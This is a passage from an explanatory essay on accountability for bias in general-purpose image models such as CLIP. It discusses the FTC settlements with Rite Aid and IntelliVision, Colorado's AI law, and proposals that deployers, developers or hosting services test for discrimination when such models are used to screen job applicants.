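Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had added poor-quality pictures to the database and had not tracked false alarms. Staff followed and searched customers, including an eleven-year-old girl, because of wrong matches. False alarms were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty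 of accuracy, but the FTC still held Rite Aid, as the deployer, responsible for checking. The settlement banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for security.

IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The settlement forbids the company to misrepresent how accurate its software is for different groups and requires competent testing before it makes claims about that accuracy.

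If the clothing shop were American, the Rite Aid case would be a warning against screening applicants with an untested model, though the FTC would first have to show the practice caused substantial harm. The IntelliVision case would matter to a host that advertised its CLIP endpoint as unbiased. Most of the hosts described earlier make no such claim, and some barely mention bias. Leaving out a known and important limitation can also be deceptive, but neither settlement tested this for a general-purpose image model. A vendor that reads only the IntelliVision case might decide that saying as little as possible is safest.

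Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on AI used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to document a system's known limitations and how they had evaluated it, while deployers had to complete yearly impact assessments and offer people an appeal. In 2025, legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, partly to allow time for changes, so the original text may not describe an employer's duties in December 2026.

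The original is still a useful model for how to treat small firms. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the impact assessment, but only if, among other conditions, it used the system for purposes its developer had disclosed as intended. The 20-person shop would be small enough but would have trouble meeting that condition, because OpenAI lists no deployed use of CLIP as intended. This leaves the burden of testing on firms that improvise with typed labels, which is riskier than buying a properly documented recruitment product that could qualify for the exemption.

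### Tests by the deployer, with more information from suppliers

Whether a system is fair depends on how people use it, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that in advance. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, conclude that regulators should require certain procedures instead of particular outcomes. They divide the work in two:

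- Providers study how their training decisions affect bias later on, or publish enough for outsiders to do so. They also disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields.
- Deployers disclose how they use the model and which groups their users belong to, with sensitive details going only to auditors and agencies. They also evaluate the system in its real setting, before and after launch.

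Their broad definition of a provider includes model hubs such as Hugging Face and companies that offer models through APIs. The Commission's guidelines are narrower. If a developer uploads a model to a repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner.

Raman and colleagues have two main reasons for giving providers less direct responsibility: researchers don't yet know how reliably bias in a pretrained model carries over into systems built on it, and removing bias can damage legitimate uses. For example, a language model that can't produce racist text may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Raman and colleagues still expect providers to deal with flagrant problems, such as a dataset in which every picture of some group is offensive.

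Proponents want lists of deployers because one model's errors can affect the same person in many places. If fifty employers screened applicants with the same version of CLIP and similar labels, all fifty might reject the same people, and no employer could see this in its own records.

The proposal assigns the main test to the shop, since only the shop knows that it has started typing labels for people. It would also not apply to the product sorter. Raman and colleagues would base the amount of oversight on how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how many it affects and which groups bear the harm. This suits CLIP better than a threshold based on training compute, because a small model can do serious damage in hiring.

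The argument from uncertain bias transfer is weaker here because it concerns models that someone has trained further. The shop uses CLIP as released, so CLIP's developer influences the results more directly.

The shop also has too few applicants for a good test. Suppose 30 of its 300 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the model shortlists 3 of them (10%) and 54 of the other 270 (20%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12, so the shop can't tell whether the gap comes from bias or chance. A host with a hundred such customers could measure the gap much more precisely by combining their results, provided the customers used similar labels and consented.

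Disclosure is also limited by what records exist. A host can list its paying customers, but OpenAI has no list of the people who downloaded CLIP, and someone who got their copy from another user may not appear in anyone's records.

Raman and colleagues also warn against relying on human oversight to catch bias. New York City's law on automated hiring exempted tools with a person in charge, and studies have found that such people often fail to prevent bias. The same concern applies to the AI Act's requirement that a deployer assign somebody to oversee a high-risk system, and in a 20-person business that person may well be the manager who chose the labels.

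### More duties for developers

Other researchers would expect more from the companies at the start of the chain. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh write that the result of an AI system often depends on several companies connected by flows of data, each of which can see only part of the chain. They call the limit of what a company can see the "accountability horizon". The shop can see the host's endpoint but not how OpenAI collected the training pairs, and OpenAI can't see the shop. Large suppliers also set the terms on which everyone else gets access.

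The best argument for giving developers more duties is that testing would need to be done only once. OpenAI or Google could test a model on a hundred common lists of labels, including ones about jobs and character, and publish the results by gender, ethnicity and age for the benefit of every customer. If each of 10,000 small firms had to run its own tests, most would do so badly or not at all. Unlike customers, developers can also change the training data, as Google did to reduce bias in SigLIP 2.

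For the product sorter, a published score for clothing categories would help, but a quick test on the shop's own photographs would be better. For the applicants, a developer's test could show that CLIP rates some groups as "reliable" more often than others, which might persuade the manager to stop. But a reassuring result would be dangerous, because the manager could take equal rates across groups as proof that the scores measure reliability, when a model that chose applicants at random would also pass the test.

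A published test can't cover every list of labels either. In 2021, OpenAI did much of what this proposal calls for by publishing bias results and advising against deployment, but several hosts then left out the advice. A rule requiring developers to publish test results would also need to require hosts to pass them on.

Cost is a further objection. A large company can afford extensive testing, but many CLIP-style models come from universities and non-profit groups such as LAION. If the law placed heavy duties on anyone who published a model, some of these groups might stop publishing, and customers would depend more on the large suppliers that Cobbe, Veale and Singh worry about. This is the usual argument for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. A duty that grew with the developer's income would avoid some of the damage, but the least tested models would then face the lightest rules.

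### Checks by the host

If the shop changed its labels from "coats" to "a reliable employee", neither the developer nor a regulator would notice, but the host would receive the new labels with the first applicant's photograph. The host knows which version of the model it runs, has a contract with the shop and can suspend the account. In 2020, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues proposed that companies selling AI services monitor their customers' use for signs of misuse.

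A host could ask new customers whether they will classify people, and give those who say yes the developer's warnings and a short test procedure. It could also pause requests that contain labels such as "criminal" or "employee" until the customer confirms that they have tested their list of labels. A shop could then sort coats without interruption, while a manager classifying job applicants would get a warning before seeing any scores.

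EU law already has a similar rule for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists usage restrictions, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and it expects more of providers that keep control through a platform or web interface. The ban doesn't apply to CLIP, which only scores images, but it weakens the argument that a company can't be responsible for what its customers type.

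The comparison is limited because an intimate image is usually recognisable as one, while the meaning of a label depends on its use. "Gorilla" is a sensible label at a zoo, and "employee" might be part of a list for sorting staff portraits from product pictures. A filter strict enough to catch every harmful list would also flag many harmless ones, and customers would soon learn to click through the warning. A host would also have to inspect what its customers send, and a clinic or a women's refuge might have good reasons to refuse this.

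Some customers could avoid the check without meaning to. If the host sells only image embeddings, the shop can compute the embeddings of its labels on its own computer with a downloaded copy of the same model, so the host never receives the labels. Someone who downloads the whole model uses it without a host. Checks by hosts would therefore mainly reach people who use a ready-made comparison service or web form, including most people who can't program.

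The check would also be only as reliable as the customer's answer. The manager could tick a box saying the labels had passed a test, and the host would have no easy way to know whether this was true. The host could ask for the test results, but somebody there would have to read them, which would cost far more than the price of classifying 300 photographs.
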